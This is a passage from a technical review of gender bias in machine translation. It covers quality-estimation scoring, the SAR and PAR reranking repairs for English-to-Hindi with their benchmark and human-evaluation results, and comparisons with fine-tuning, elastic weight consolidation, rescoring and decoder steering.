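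The correction can also reverse the preference. In the sentence about "all those adventurers", CometKiwi 22 scored the masculine Spanish translation 0.7605 and the feminine one 0.7467. The language model rated both 0.95, but the detector found a cue only when given the feminine version, so only that version's score changed. It rose to 0.8420, which implies a weight of about 47% on the language model's rating. A reranker shouldn't use either score to settle an ambiguous gender. It can keep the usual translation or let the user choose.

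The same problem can arise in a sentence with an explicit gender cue if it also mentions someone whose gender is unknown. In the broker example, a QE score that favours masculine forms will tend to favour translations in which the client is a man.

Zaranis and colleagues also found that most QE metrics scored gender-neutral translations lower than gendered ones, even when the source gave no gender. They used professional translations into German, Italian and Spanish. *FairQE* reduced this penalty but did not remove it. With CometKiwi 22, the average neutral score in German rose from 97.4% to 98.0% of the gendered score. Some of the penalty may come from other differences in wording, since making a translation neutral often takes more than changing a word ending. If a user has asked for neutral forms, the filter should treat "neutral" as a required value, just like "feminine" or "masculine".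 QE then ranks only neutral candidates, as long as the checker can recognise them.

A wrongly inferred cue does the most harm, because the filter then discards the correct candidates and they can no longer be selected, even though QE alone might have picked one of them. In the tests by Saunders and colleagues, such mistakes were not common enough to cancel the benefit of reranking.

A developer could use QE as a warning instead. If a discarded candidate scores much higher than the chosen one, the program could check the cue again or send the sentence to a human translator. The comparison should use two versions that differ only in gender, so that better wording doesn't trigger the warning. Because most QE scores favour masculine translations, this check would still raise more false alarms about women than about men. The program should therefore not change the gender because of a warning alone.

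## The cost in fluency, measured in English-to-Hindi translation

A candidate with the right gender may read worse than the translation it replaces. In the German, Spanish and Hebrew experiments, BLEU hardly changed, and a repair often had to alter only an article and a noun. Hindi is harder because the most natural translation of a sentence often has no word that could show the person's gender. The system then has to restructure the sentence or add a word, and readers may notice. Savi and colleagues measured how many gender cues two such repairs preserved and how natural the results sounded to people fluent in Hindi.

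### How a fluent Hindi sentence hides gender

The Hindi pronoun "vah" means both "he" and "she", so readers usually learn a person's gender from the verb. But the verb doesn't always agree with that person. Hall's *"Unnatural" gender in Hindi*, a chapter on grammar and gender identity, gives the general rule that the verb agrees with its subject if the subject has no case marker, and otherwise with the object.

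In these examples, (m.) and (f.) show masculine and feminine forms.

| Hindi | Word for word | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Vah project pura karti hai | he/she, project (m.), complete (m.), does (f.), is | She completes the project |
| Usne project pura kiya | he/she + "ne", project (m.), complete (m.), did (m.) | He or she completed the project |
| Usne pariyojana puri ki | he/she + "ne", project (f.), complete (f.), did (f.) | He or she completed the project |
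| Use ek puraskar mila | to him/her, an, award (m.), came (m.) | He or she received an award |
| Vah ek kushal babysitter hai | he/she, a, skilled, babysitter, is | He or she is a skilled babysitter |

In the first sentence, "karti" agrees with the subject and shows that she is a woman. The next two have the marker "ne", so the verb agrees with the word for "project" and doesn't show the person's gender. If the object also has a marker, as in "Usne larki ko dekha" ("He or she saw the girl"), the verb agrees with neither the subject nor the object and is masculine by default.

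Avoiding "ne" is not enough to make gender visible, as the last two sentences show. In "Use ek puraskar mila", the recipient has a different case marker, and the verb agrees with the award. In the babysitter sentence, "hai" ("is") has the same form for men and women.

Savi and colleagues also blame respectful plurals, but these hide gender only sometimes. Bhatt and Davis, in *Number, Honor, and Agreement in Hindi-Urdu*, give the example "Mina-ji lambi hain" ("Mina, whom I respect, is tall"). The verb "hain" is plural, but the adjective "lambi" is still feminine, and for a respected man it would be "lambe". The sentence doesn't show gender when it has no adjective or verb form that marks it, as in "Ve engineer hain" ("He or she is an engineer"), or when the respectful pronoun combines with "ne" to give "unhonne". A program that treats every respectful plural as hiding gender would reject some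 good translations.

Titles can mislead a program too. Hall notes that Hindi speakers also use the masculine title "sahab" ("sir") respectfully for women, so a "doctor sahab" may be a woman.

### The benchmark and the two repairs

Savi and colleagues built a benchmark of 37,345 English sentences in twelve categories, using 45 professions and 30 Indian names. They tried to repair only the 15,750 sentences in which a word such as "he" or "she" settles the person's gender. This target subset is half male and half female, and has three types of sentence:

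- **Explicit gender (7,500 sentences):** the cue is the subject or right next to it, as in "She started working as a social worker in 2020."
- **Late binding (2,250):** the cue comes after the person, as in "The engineer completed the project. Later, she received an award."
- **Coreference (6,000):** the sentence has two people and one pronoun, as in "The engineer met with the nurse because he needed advice."

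(All three types have an explicit cue in the sense used so far, despite the name of the first.)

Before any repair, four of the five systems in the study had an overall accuracy of 57% to 59%, and the fifth, Helsinki's OPUS-MT, had 48%. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 57.18% overall but only 11.07% on the target subset, so it must have been right on about 91% of the other sentences, presumably because a translation that doesn't show gender counts as correct when the English doesn't specify it. For the same reason, a developer could easily mistake a change that lowers accuracy on the target subset for an improvement. For example, the instruction to preserve gender lowered Sarvam's accuracy on that subset but raised its overall accuracy by two points.

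The marker "ne" appeared in 87.4% of GPT-4o-mini's translations of the target subset and 84.5% of Sarvam's. Sentences about completed actions are useful for studying how gender gets lost, but a benchmark with so many of them can't show how often it gets lost in ordinary text.

Both repairs choose from five GPT-4o-mini candidates, plus Sarvam's own translation when Sarvam is the system under repair. They differ in what they ask for and how they choose:

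- **The Source-Aware Reranker (SAR)** uses the weighted sum of quality, gender and a penalty for hiding constructions. It looks for a candidate whose grammar shows the person's gender.
- **The Phenomenon-Aware Reranker (PAR)** first works out which of the three types the English sentence belongs to and uses a prompt written for that type. It lets the model add "mahila" ("woman") or "purush" ("man") where the grammar alone would hide the gender, then chooses by matching candidates against lists of gendered words.

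SAR is designed to avoid the construction that hides gender, while PAR can keep it and add a word that shows the gender. PAR also changes the prompts, so its results reflect both better candidates and a different way of choosing among them.

### What the automatic check found

The table gives the share of target sentences whose gender cue survived in the Hindi, according to the automatic checker.

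| System and repair | Explicit gender | Late binding | Coreference | All target sentences | Translations with "ne" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, no repair | 21.1% | 7.2% | 0.0% | 11.07% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini with SAR | 59.4% | 9.2% | 1.5% | 30.17% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini with PAR | 64.4% | 49.5% | 44.0% | 54.47% | 84.0% |
| Sarvam, no repair | 26.7% | 7.8% | 5.7% | 15.99% | 84.5% |
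| Sarvam with SAR | 61.0% | 9.7% | 5.3% | 32.47% | 75.5% |
| Sarvam with PAR | 59.6% | 27.2% | 45.7% | 49.66% | 83.4% |

PAR raised accuracy by 43 points for GPT-4o-mini and 34 points for Sarvam. It rarely made a translation worse by this measure. For Sarvam, it corrected 5,356 sentences and made 53 incorrect.

SAR and PAR performed almost equally well on explicit-gender sentences, with SAR slightly ahead for Sarvam. These sentences account for more than 95% of SAR's improvement in both systems. SAR barely improved the other two types, where PAR gained most of its lead.

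Most of the candidates for both systems came from GPT-4o-mini, so their results don't independently confirm each other. PAR reached 49.5% on late-binding sentences for GPT-4o-mini but only 27.2% for Sarvam, which is hard to explain because Sarvam's pool also had five GPT-4o-mini candidates. Perhaps PAR's stricter threshold for sentences with several clauses made it fall back on Sarvam's original translation more often.

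### Why the candidate pool limits SAR

Savi and colleagues removed parts of SAR's scoring formula to find out which parts mattered.

| What the formula included | GPT-4o-mini | Sarvam |
|---|---|---|
| No reranking | 11.07% | 15.99% |
| Quality only | 11.39% | 15.66% |
| Gender only | 29.24% | 31.68% |
| Quality and gender | 29.24% | 31.57% |
| Quality, gender and the penalty | 30.17% | 32.47% |

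Reranking by quality alone was no better than not reranking. Reranking by gender produced nearly all of the improvement, and penalizing constructions that hide gender added about one point.

A reranker that scores only gender should find a candidate that preserves the cue whenever the pool has one and the program recognises it. It failed on about 70% of the sentences, most likely because all five candidates had lost the cue. In that case, no formula could have picked a good one. Similarly, SAR penalises the "ne" construction, but three quarters of the translations it chose still had it, so most pools probably had no suitable alternative.

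If each of the five candidates preserved the cue independently and as often as GPT-4o-mini's unrepaired translations did, then by the coverage formula the pool would contain a correct candidate for 69% of explicit-gender sentences and 31% of late-binding ones. SAR reached 59.4% and 9.2%. The large shortfall on late-binding sentences suggests that the model preserved the cue almost every time for a few sentences and almost never for the rest, so drawing more candidates with the same prompt would help little.

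PAR used the same model and pool size but different prompts, and its accuracy on coreference sentences was 44.0% instead of 1.5%. GPT-4o-mini could evidently write translations that showed the gender, but seldom did so unless the prompt asked for it. The evidence for this limit is indirect, since the study doesn't report how many pools contained a correct candidate.

### Which parts of PAR matter

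A second experiment tested PAR's two main components separately on GPT-4o-mini: permission to add gendered words, and prompts written for each type of sentence.

| Ingredients used | All target sentences | Explicit gender | Late binding | Coreference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20.8% | 40.2% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| Added words only | 30.1% | 57.0% | 3.6% | 6.4% |
| Special prompts only | 32.6% | 23.7% | 100.0% | 18.5% |
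| Both | 54.5% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 44.0% |

The first row is a control that uses neither the added words nor the special prompts. It still chooses from a pool of candidates, which is why it scores higher than the unrepaired 11.07%. Compared with this control, the added words gained 9.3 points and the special prompts gained 11.8. Using both gained 33.7 points, well over the sum of the separate gains.

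The special prompt and the added word solve different problems, which would explain why they work better together. In "The engineer met with the nurse because he needed advice", the prompt makes the model first identify who "he" refers to, which is the engineer. The added word then gives the model a way to show the engineer's gender in Hindi. On coreference sentences, neither method was enough alone, with scores of 6.4% and 18.5%.

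Both ingredients change the model's output, which means much of PAR's gain comes from generation. Applying SAR's formula to PAR's candidates could show how much, but the researchers did not report such a test.

The perfect score on late-binding sentences is suspicious. The checker accepted all 2,250 translations produced with special prompts and no added words, but half as many when added words were allowed. Since the checker makes mistakes, the perfect score may mean that the prompt produced a pattern the checker always accepts. Human judgements are a better guide for this type of sentence.

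### What Hindi readers thought

Two annotators fluent in Hindi compared unrepaired translations with PAR's on 150 sentences, 50 of each type. They saw the English sentence and both Hindi versions in random order, without knowing which was which. For each version, they judged whether a reader could tell from the Hindi which gender the English expressed, then rated its fluency from 1 to 5. A score of 5 meant fully natural Hindi, 3 meant acceptable but noticeably unnatural, and 2 meant understandable but clearly awkward. Finally, they chose the version they preferred or called it a tie.

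| Type of sentence | Gender preserved, no repair | Gender preserved, PAR | Fluency, no repair | Fluency, PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit gender | 15.0% | 80.0% | 4.15 | 4.06 |
| Late binding | 6.0% | 77.0% | 4.57 | 2.67 |
| Coreference | 10.0% | 87.0% | 4.35 | 3.37 |
| All | 10.3% | 81.3% | 4.36 | 3.37 |

PAR preserved gender in about eight times as many translations but lowered fluency by one point. Both differences are far larger than the margin of error. The 95% confidence interval for gender preservation is 7.0% to 14.0% without PAR and 76.7% to 85.7% with it. For fluency, the interval is 4.28 to 4.43 without PAR and 3.22 to 3.50 with it.

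The loss in fluency depends heavily on the type of sentence. Explicit-gender sentences lost only 0.09 points, while late-binding sentences lost 1.90, falling from nearly native quality to somewhere between awkward and acceptable.

Of 300 judgements, the annotators preferred the unrepaired version in 42.3% (about 127) and PAR's version in 39.3% (about 118), and called the rest ties. The difference is too small to show a real preference, so the annotators seem to have valued the preserved gender about as much as the lost fluency. Ordinary readers might not agree, because they wouldn't see the English or know that a cue was missing, and the annotators had just answered a question about gender when they made their choice.

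SAR went through the same kind of evaluation, also with 150 sentences. It raised preservation by 8.3 points with almost no loss of fluency.

The annotators found preserved gender in more of PAR's translations than the automatic checker did. On coreference sentences, their figure was 87.0%, while the checker's was at most 45.7% on either system. The checker looks for some of the same words as the reranker, which could have inflated PAR's scores, but here the checker seems to have been too strict.

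Judging gender in Hindi is difficult even for professionals. Currey, Nădejde and colleagues (2022) asked two professional translators per language to judge the output of commercial systems for *MT-GenEval*, a test set for gender in translation from English into eight languages. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.70 for Hindi, the lowest of the eight, and 0.96 for German. For correct human translations into Hindi, alpha was only 0.25, though it tends to be low when nearly every item deserves the same label. Savi and colleagues don't report how often their annotators agreed, so the results for each type, which rest on 50 sentences, are less certain than the overall ones.

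### Repairs that read well and repairs that don't

SAR's best results avoid the construction that hides the subject's gender, and they add no extra gender word. For "She started working as a social worker in 2020", the original translation has "usne ... kaam karna shuru kiya" ("he or she started working"). SAR selected a version with "vah ... karyarat hui" ("she became employed"), in which "hui" is feminine. This wording is a little more formal.

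PAR works well on the babysitter sentence. The verb, "hai", is the same for every gender, so PAR chose "ek kushal mahila babysitter" ("a skilled woman babysitter").

PAR does badly on "The clerk completed the project. Later, he received an award." The original translation of the second sentence, "Baad mein, use ek puraskar mila", is natural but doesn't show the clerk's gender. PAR's version begins "Baad mein, vah purush ne", roughly "Later, that man". Savi and colleagues call this an unnatural way to refer back to the clerk, since a reader could take "that man" to be someone new.

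The phrase is also ungrammatical. Bhatt and Davis explain that the Hindi word for "that" changes form before a case marker, so the phrase should be "us purush ne". A stronger model or a grammar check might have avoided this, so some of the fluency cost probably comes from GPT-4o-mini's mistakes in Hindi rather than from the decision to show gender.

Late-binding sentences may also have better solutions. If the award winner is a female engineer, the translation could call her "mahila engineer" in the first sentence and leave the second unchanged. Or it could say "Baad mein vah puraskar se sammanit hui" ("Later she was honoured with an award"), where the verb is feminine. These examples are invented, and finding out whether readers prefer them would take another human study.

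PAR sometimes adds an unnecessary word. In the earlier example of the woman who became an engineer, the verb "bani" is already feminine. A program could prevent this by checking the verb first and allowing "mahila" only if the grammar doesn't show the gender.

### Choosing where to use PAR

A developer doesn't have to use PAR on every sentence. PAR already identifies each sentence's type, so it could repair some types and leave the others unchanged. The human evaluation results show roughly what to expect from this mixed policy.

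If PAR repairs only explicit-gender sentences, the other two types keep their original scores. With equal numbers of each type, preservation is (80 + 6 + 10) / 3 = 32.0%, and fluency is (4.06 + 4.57 + 4.35) / 3 = 4.33. The table also shows the results weighted by the mix of sentences in the target subset, which is 48% explicit-gender, 14% late-binding and 38% coreference.

| Sentences that PAR repairs | Preserved, equal shares | Fluency, equal shares | Preserved, benchmark shares | Fluency, benchmark shares |
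|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3% | 4.36 | 11.8% | 4.29 |
| Explicit gender | 32.0% | 4.33 | 42.8% | 4.24 |
| Explicit gender and coreference | 57.7% | 4.00 | 72.1% | 3.87 |
| All three types | 81.3% | 3.37 | 82.2% | 3.60 |

Repairing explicit-gender sentences barely reduces fluency. Adding coreference sentences is the natural next step, because it preserves gender more often than adding late-binding sentences (57.7% against 55.7% with equal shares) and keeps fluency higher (4.00 against 3.69).

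Where to stop depends on how much fluency a preserved cue is worth. Let v be the number of fluency points a developer would give up on one sentence to preserve the gender in it. PAR is then worth using on a type of sentence if v times the gain in preservation is greater than the average loss of fluency. The break-even value is the loss divided by the gain:

- **Explicit gender:** 0.09 / 0.65 = 0.14 points
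- **Coreference:** 0.98 / 0.77 = 1.27 points
- **Late binding:** 1.90 / 0.71 = 2.68 points

For someone willing to give up one point of fluency, only explicit-gender sentences are worth repairing. At two points, coreference sentences are too, and at three points, all sentences are. A news site might accept only a small loss, while a translator of medical or legal records might accept a larger one, since a mistake about who did what can matter more there than style.

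When readability matters most, using PAR only on explicit-gender sentences may be better than using SAR, the default Savi and colleagues recommend. In their figures, this use of PAR raises preservation by 21.7 points and lowers average fluency by 0.03, while SAR raises preservation by 8.3 points. The two repairs were evaluated separately, and a difference as small as 0.03 could be chance, so they need a direct comparison.

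The calculation also treats every failure alike. If PAR misreads a pronoun and adds "mahila" to a man's job title, the translation misstates his gender, which the original translation would usually have left open. The human results only cover whether the cue survived, so they don't show how many of PAR's failures introduced a false gender. This risk is probably highest in coreference sentences, where the model has to choose between two people, which is a reason to set a threshold somewhat higher than 1.27 for those sentences.

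### Are the added words themselves a fault?

One objection to PAR is that a good translator would not render "she" and "engineer" as "mahila engineer". The phrase draws attention to the person's gender, much as "woman engineer" does in English, while "she" indicates it only in passing. A fluency rating may not reflect this problem, because a phrase can be fluent and still draw attention to gender.

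Hindi usage only partly supports the objection. The sociologists Bijayani Mishra and Harsh Vardhan, writing for the Indian news site Scroll.in, observe that women in jobs associated with men "almost always" get the prefix "mahila", as in "mahila doctor" and "mahila police". This is consistent with the tiny loss of fluency on explicit-gender sentences. But Mishra and Vardhan cite the habit as an example of sexism in everyday language, because it treats a woman in the job as an exception. A system that added "mahila" to every woman's profession would spread this habit.

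There is no such custom of putting "purush" before men's job titles, so PAR may reduce fluency more in sentences about men. Savi and colleagues don't publish separate fluency scores for sentences about men and women. Marking a job title as male can also reinforce a stereotype. An annotator for *MT-GenEval* who had to write a male version of an English sentence about a nurse changed "nurse" to "male nurse". Currey and colleagues had forbidden such changes and saw this one as a sign that the annotator thought of nurses as women.

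Currey and colleagues told the professional translators who worked on their test set not to mark gender where it would sound unnatural. In the Hindi part of the development data, 84.7% of the translations still showed the person's gender, which is strong evidence that natural Hindi can usually keep the cue. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 10.3% in the human study, because these sentences came from Wikipedia and many have several words that can show gender. But the translators left gender out of the remaining 15.3%, so a system probably shouldn't force it into every sentence.

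It would be sensible to prefer a candidate whose verb or adjective shows the gender, and to accept an added word only if no such candidate exists. The program could also check the surrounding text first. If "She completed the project" comes just before "She was happy", the Hindi for the second sentence is "Vah khush thi", and "thi" already shows that she is a woman. Adding "mahila" to the first sentence would then make it less fluent and add almost no information. The benchmark's explicit-gender and coreference examples are single sentences, so a translation gets little credit for gender that a reader would learn from a later sentence.

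## Reranking compared with retraining, fine-tuning and other repairs

The Hindi repairs did not change any model's weights. Most other repairs do, and some change how the model selects words. Few studies compare these approaches directly. In the most useful comparison, which covers translation from English into German, Spanish and Hebrew, the approaches had similar results.

### What each repair changes

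| Repair | What it changes | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | All the weights, which the model learns again from balanced or gender-tagged text | The training data and a full training run |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through a little further training | The weights and a small set of translations |
| Instruction tuning | The weights, through training on requests and good answers | The weights and a set of written instructions |
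| Prompting | Only the request | A model that follows instructions |
| Steering the decoder | The probability of each next word during translation | Access to those probabilities |
| Rewriting the output | The gendered words in a finished translation | A second model or grammar rules |
| Reranking | The choice among finished translations | Several candidates and a gender check |

A gender tag is an extra symbol, given to the model with the sentence, that indicates a person's gender. Saunders and Byrne point out that a single tag for the whole sentence doesn't suit text about several people.

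### Fine-tuning on 388 sentences

Saunders and Byrne took 194 job titles and wrote two English sentences for each, such as "The engineer finished his work" and "The engineer finished her work". They translated the sentences by machine and checked the translations by hand. Fine-tuning a translation model on the 388 sentences took minutes on one graphics processor (GPU).

Fine-tuning risks catastrophic forgetting, where a model improves on the new material but becomes much worse at what it could do before. The model uses the same weights for every sentence, so a change that helps with "The engineer finished her work" may worsen the translation of a news report. Saunders (2021), in *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, describes a related problem, overfitting, where the model handles the new examples well but does badly on anything slightly different.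 Both problems are more likely when the training set is 388 nearly identical sentences.

The table gives WinoMT accuracy and, after the slash, BLEU on general text.

| Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60.1% / 42.7 | 49.6% / 27.8 | 51.3% / 23.8 |
| Fine-tuning on gender-swapped training text | 64.0% / 42.5 | 52.8% / 27.7 | 48.3% / 23.8 |
| Fine-tuning on 388 sentences, stopped early | 78.3% / 40.8 | 68.6% / 26.7 | 65.7% / 22.9 |
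| Fine-tuning on 388 sentences, to the end | 85.3% / 36.5 | 72.4% / 25.3 | 72.6% / 22.5 |
| Fine-tuning on 388 sentences, with a penalty | 74.2% / 42.2 | 67.8% / 27.2 | 65.2% / 23.3 |
| Old model's output, rescored by the fully tuned model | 81.7% / 42.5 | 68.4% / 27.7 | 63.8% / 23.6 |

Full fine-tuning gave the highest accuracy in all three languages, but it lowered the German BLEU score by 6.2 points, a serious loss for a general translation system. Stopping fine-tuning once BLEU had fallen by 5% on a validation set kept more than half of the accuracy gain in each language and limited the German loss to 1.9 points.

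The model might simply have learned the feminine forms of jobs that appear in WinoMT. To test this, the researchers replaced the sentences containing those jobs with others such as "The tall woman finished her work." Accuracy still reached 71.2% in German, 64.1% in Spanish and 56.5% in Hebrew. These improvements were 61%, 76% and 36% as large as those of the model they had stopped early, so vocabulary explains part of the improvement, and more of it in Hebrew.

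Balancing the existing training text worked much less well. Saunders and Byrne swapped words such as "he" and "she" in the English and had the original model translate the new sentences. They then fine-tuned on both the old and new pairs, which took several hours. Because the original model was biased, many of the new translations presumably had the wrong gender.

These scores don't show that models fine-tuned on such one-person sentences tend to apply the pronoun's gender to everybody in a sentence.

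### Two ways to limit forgetting

The penalty in the table is elastic weight consolidation (EWC). It discourages training from moving the weights that the old model relied on most:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × Σ F_j × (θ_j − θ_j,old)²

Here θ_j is the current value of weight j, and θ_j,old is its value before fine-tuning. The Fisher information, F_j, estimates how sensitive the old model was to that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose λ is 1, and F is 10 for one weight and 0.1 for another. Moving the first weight by 0.2 from its old value adds 0.4 to the loss, while moving the second by the same amount adds only 0.004. Because training reduces the loss, it will mostly change the second weight.

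With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), BLEU fell by about half a point in each language. In Spanish and Hebrew, the EWC model was almost as accurate as the one stopped early. In German, its accuracy was 4.1 points lower than that of the model stopped early, and its BLEU score was 1.4 points higher.

In rescoring, the original model writes the first translation, and the fully tuned model runs the gender-constrained search on it. The tuned model can change only gendered forms, so it can't damage the rest of the sentence. Rescoring kept 85% of the accuracy gain in German, 82% in Spanish and 58% in Hebrew, with almost no loss of BLEU. Saunders and Byrne attribute the lower Hebrew figure to a weak original model, since rescoring can correct a noun's inflection only if the first translation contains that noun.

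Unlike reranking by agreement, rescoring needs no separate tool to link "she" to the doctor. The tuned model has to make the connection itself.

### Rewriting the output of commercial systems

Rescoring needs only the text of the first translation, so it can also rewrite the output of someone else's system. Saunders and Byrne tried this on WinoMT translations that Stanovsky and colleagues had collected from four commercial services in 2019.

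| Service | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 74.1% → 82.0% | 47.3% → 65.8% | 48.1% → 63.9% |
| Google | 59.4% → 80.0% | 53.1% → 68.9% | 53.7% → 64.6% |
| Amazon | 62.4% → 81.8% | 59.4% → 71.1% | 50.5% → 62.8% |
| SYSTRAN | 48.6% → 78.4% | 45.6% → 66.0% | 46.6% → 62.5% |

Accuracy rose in all twelve cases. In German the gap between the best and worst service shrank from 25.5 points to 3.6, which suggests that the inflection table and the rescoring model, rather than the service, limit accuracy. These services have changed a great deal since 2019, so the gains are a poor guide to what the method would add now. A developer who only wants to use a web service also has to train and fine-tune a second translation model for each language pair, which takes a lot of work.

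### Fine-tuning against reranking

Saunders and colleagues later ran tuned-model rescoring and reranking on the same test. In this comparison, reranking includes gender-constrained search and uses inferred cues.

| Beam | Method | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tuned-model rescoring | 79.4% | 62.2% | 53.1% |
| 4 | Reranking the untouched model | 76.4% | 53.9% | 53.6% |
| 4 | Both | 81.9% | 68.9% | 56.6% |
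| 20 | Tuned-model rescoring | 79.6% | 62.1% | 52.8% |
| 20 | Reranking the untouched model | 81.8% | 63.5% | 62.8% |
| 20 | Both | 83.6% | 73.9% | 62.9% |

With a beam of 20, reranking the unmodified model's candidates does better than rescoring by 2.2 points in German, 1.4 in Spanish and 10.0 in Hebrew. With a beam of 4, rescoring does better in German and much better in Spanish. A wider beam helps only the methods that rerank, because rescoring alone still outputs the most probable version.

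Reranking's advantage at beam 20 also depends on which rescoring figures one uses. The 2020 paper reported 81.7%, 68.4% and 63.8% for the same method, well above the 2022 figures in Spanish and Hebrew. The original models also scored higher in 2020, at 49.6% in Spanish and 51.3% in Hebrew, compared with 47.8% and 47.5% in 2022. Saunders and colleagues suggest that different training settings or updates to WinoMT may explain the differences.

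Measuring each method against the original model in its own paper gives a fairer picture:

| Gain over the original model | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned-model rescoring (2020) | 21.6 points | 18.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Reranking with a beam of 20 (2022) | 21.7 points | 15.7 points | 15.3 points |

On this reading the two tie in German, rescoring is better in Spanish and reranking is better in Hebrew. The reranker may also have a slight advantage in the test, since it chooses candidates using much the same alignment and grammar checks that WinoMT uses for scoring. It seems safest to call the two methods about equally good. The fully tuned model, used directly, still has higher accuracy than reranking in every language, but using it means accepting damage to general translation.

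Adding reranking to the fine-tuned model raised accuracy by 4.0, 11.8 and 10.1 points with a beam size of 20, so reranking and fine-tuning must often correct different sentences. In Hebrew, however, the combination was only 0.1 points better than reranking alone, so fine-tuning would not have been worth the effort there.

### Tags and decoder steering in speech translation

Systems that translate spoken English directly into text in another language offer another comparison. The difficulty is in translating what speakers say about themselves. "I am a teacher" contains no gender cue, but Spanish needs either "profesor" or "profesora". The speaker's gender may be known from a programme or a user's settings, in which case it is an oracle cue.

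Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2023), in *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation*, repaired this by steering the decoder. They trained two small language models on web text, one on sentences with feminine forms for the speaker and one on sentences with masculine forms. They also estimated the system's own expectations by running its decoder on an average of many recordings, so that it had no particular speech to translate. The system then selects the translation with the highest value of

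log p(base) − a × log p(own expectations) + b × log p(gendered language model)

where a and b are weights that the researchers tuned for both gender accuracy and BLEU.

Suppose a woman says "I am new", and the base system gives "nuevo" a probability of 0.7 and "nueva" 0.2, a feminine-to-masculine ratio of 0.29 (all numbers here are invented). The system's own expectations are 0.6 for "nuevo" and 0.1 for "nueva", and the feminine language model gives them 0.05 and 0.6. With a and b both at 0.4, removing the expectations multiplies the ratio by 6^0.4, or 2.05, and adding the language model multiplies it by 12^0.4, or 2.70. Either change alone would leave the ratio below 1, but together they raise it to 1.58, so the system writes "nueva".

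On MuST-SHE, a test set from TED talks, steering raised accuracy on feminine forms from 45.7% to 76.7% in Spanish, from 52.0% to 79.2% in French and from 49.5% to 74.9% in Italian. BLEU was unchanged in French and fell by 0.4 in Spanish. The best earlier training-time repair used two specialised models, one fine-tuned on women's speech and one on men's. On feminine forms, steering scored 1.6 points higher than these models in Italian and practically the same in Spanish. The specialised models did better on masculine forms in French and Italian.

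A study by much the same group later that year weakens the case for steering. In *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*, Gaido, Fucci and colleagues (2023) trained a single English-to-Italian model with a tag for the speaker's gender. Both studies used the same TED-talk data and report the same feminine accuracy for the specialised models, so their figures are reasonably comparable.

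| Repair, English into Italian | Feminine forms | Masculine forms |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder steering | 74.9% | 84.9% |
| Two specialised models, fine-tuned | 73.3% | 92.5% |
| One tagged model, fine-tuned | 66.8% | 78.0% |
| One tagged model, trained from scratch | 84.0% | 92.7% |

Training from scratch with tags was 9.1 points better than steering on feminine forms. Fine-tuning with the same tags was worse than steering, apparently because the old model had already learned to judge gender by voice and kept doing so. When the tag was feminine and the voice was a man's, the fine-tuned model followed the tag for only 47.1% of words, against 69.0% for the model trained from scratch. Retraining from scratch was therefore the best repair here, but it needs the most computation, and steering is a good substitute when retraining isn't possible.

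Fine-tuning can do better with far more data. In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025), Bansal, Joshi and colleagues at Microsoft used GPT-4 to rewrite the training translations of 2 million recordings so that gendered forms matched the speaker. They fine-tuned on the rewritten translations and mixed in 20% ordinary data to prevent forgetting. Accuracy on feminine forms for the speaker rose from 10.1% to 87.1% in Spanish and from 8.8% to 84.7% in Italian. Masculine accuracy and BLEU fell only slightly.

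Those large gains are for sentences whose text contains no gender cue. Where the English words determined the gender, as in "She is a doctor", accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.1% in Spanish and from 77.1% to 80.2% in Italian. Reranking repairs sentences of this second kind, which Bansal and colleagues were not targeting. Their main model infers gender from the voice, which fails for some transgender people and for children. A second version lets the user set the gender instead, but it is somewhat less accurate when it has to infer gender from the voice.

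### Fine-tuning and prompting language models

Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, studied the reverse direction, from languages without gendered pronouns, such as Turkish and Finnish, into English. They fine-tuned mBART-50, an older translation model, on 5,430 examples they made from 1,810 sentences. The fine-tuned model scored 87.6% on their test, compared with 35.4% for a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 22.8% for Google Translate.

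The fine-tuned mBART-50's lead over GPT-4 is less impressive than it looks. GPT-4 did slightly better on sentences where logic settled who the pronoun referred to. The remaining sentences left gender open, and the expected translation used "one", as in "My daughter and son are working, and one is happy." GPT-4 almost never wrote that, and few human translators would. Fine-tuning taught mBART-50 this convention along with some real skill at pronouns. It also made general translation a little worse, lowering COMET scores in all six languages.

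Fine-tuning a language model for better translation can damage its handling of gender. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a million English–Spanish sentence pairs, then asked it for translations that reversed the person's gender from the English. This tests whether the model follows an instruction about gender, not whether it keeps the gender in the source.

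| Training | Gender instruction followed, Spanish | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 66.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 17.8% | 55.8 |
| Fine-tuning with EWC | 18.2% | 65.1 |
| Fine-tuning with gender examples mixed in | 77.9% | 61.7 |
| The same, with different wording in the examples | 17.5% | 62.0 |

EWC almost completely protected general ability, measured as an average over tests of reasoning, coding and similar skills, but it did not protect the ability to follow gender instructions. Scholz and colleagues suspect that training keeps changing the weights used for both ordinary translation and following gender instructions, whereas coding and arithmetic mostly use other weights. They did not measure this directly. It would also explain why EWC was more useful in 2020, when the skill that needed protection was general translation and the new training set was tiny.

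Adding 800 gender examples across Spanish, German and Arabic fixed the problem only when the test prompt had the same wording as the examples. Anyone who relies on prompts to produce gender variants for a candidate pool should therefore retest those exact prompts after every round of fine-tuning. Reranking would reveal that the variants were missing, but it couldn't restore them.

Instruction tuning has had mixed results. It more than doubled accuracy on women in tests by Manna and colleagues, but the Polish experiments in *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* (2025) suggest that tuning with too few gender-sensitive translation examples can corrupt a model.

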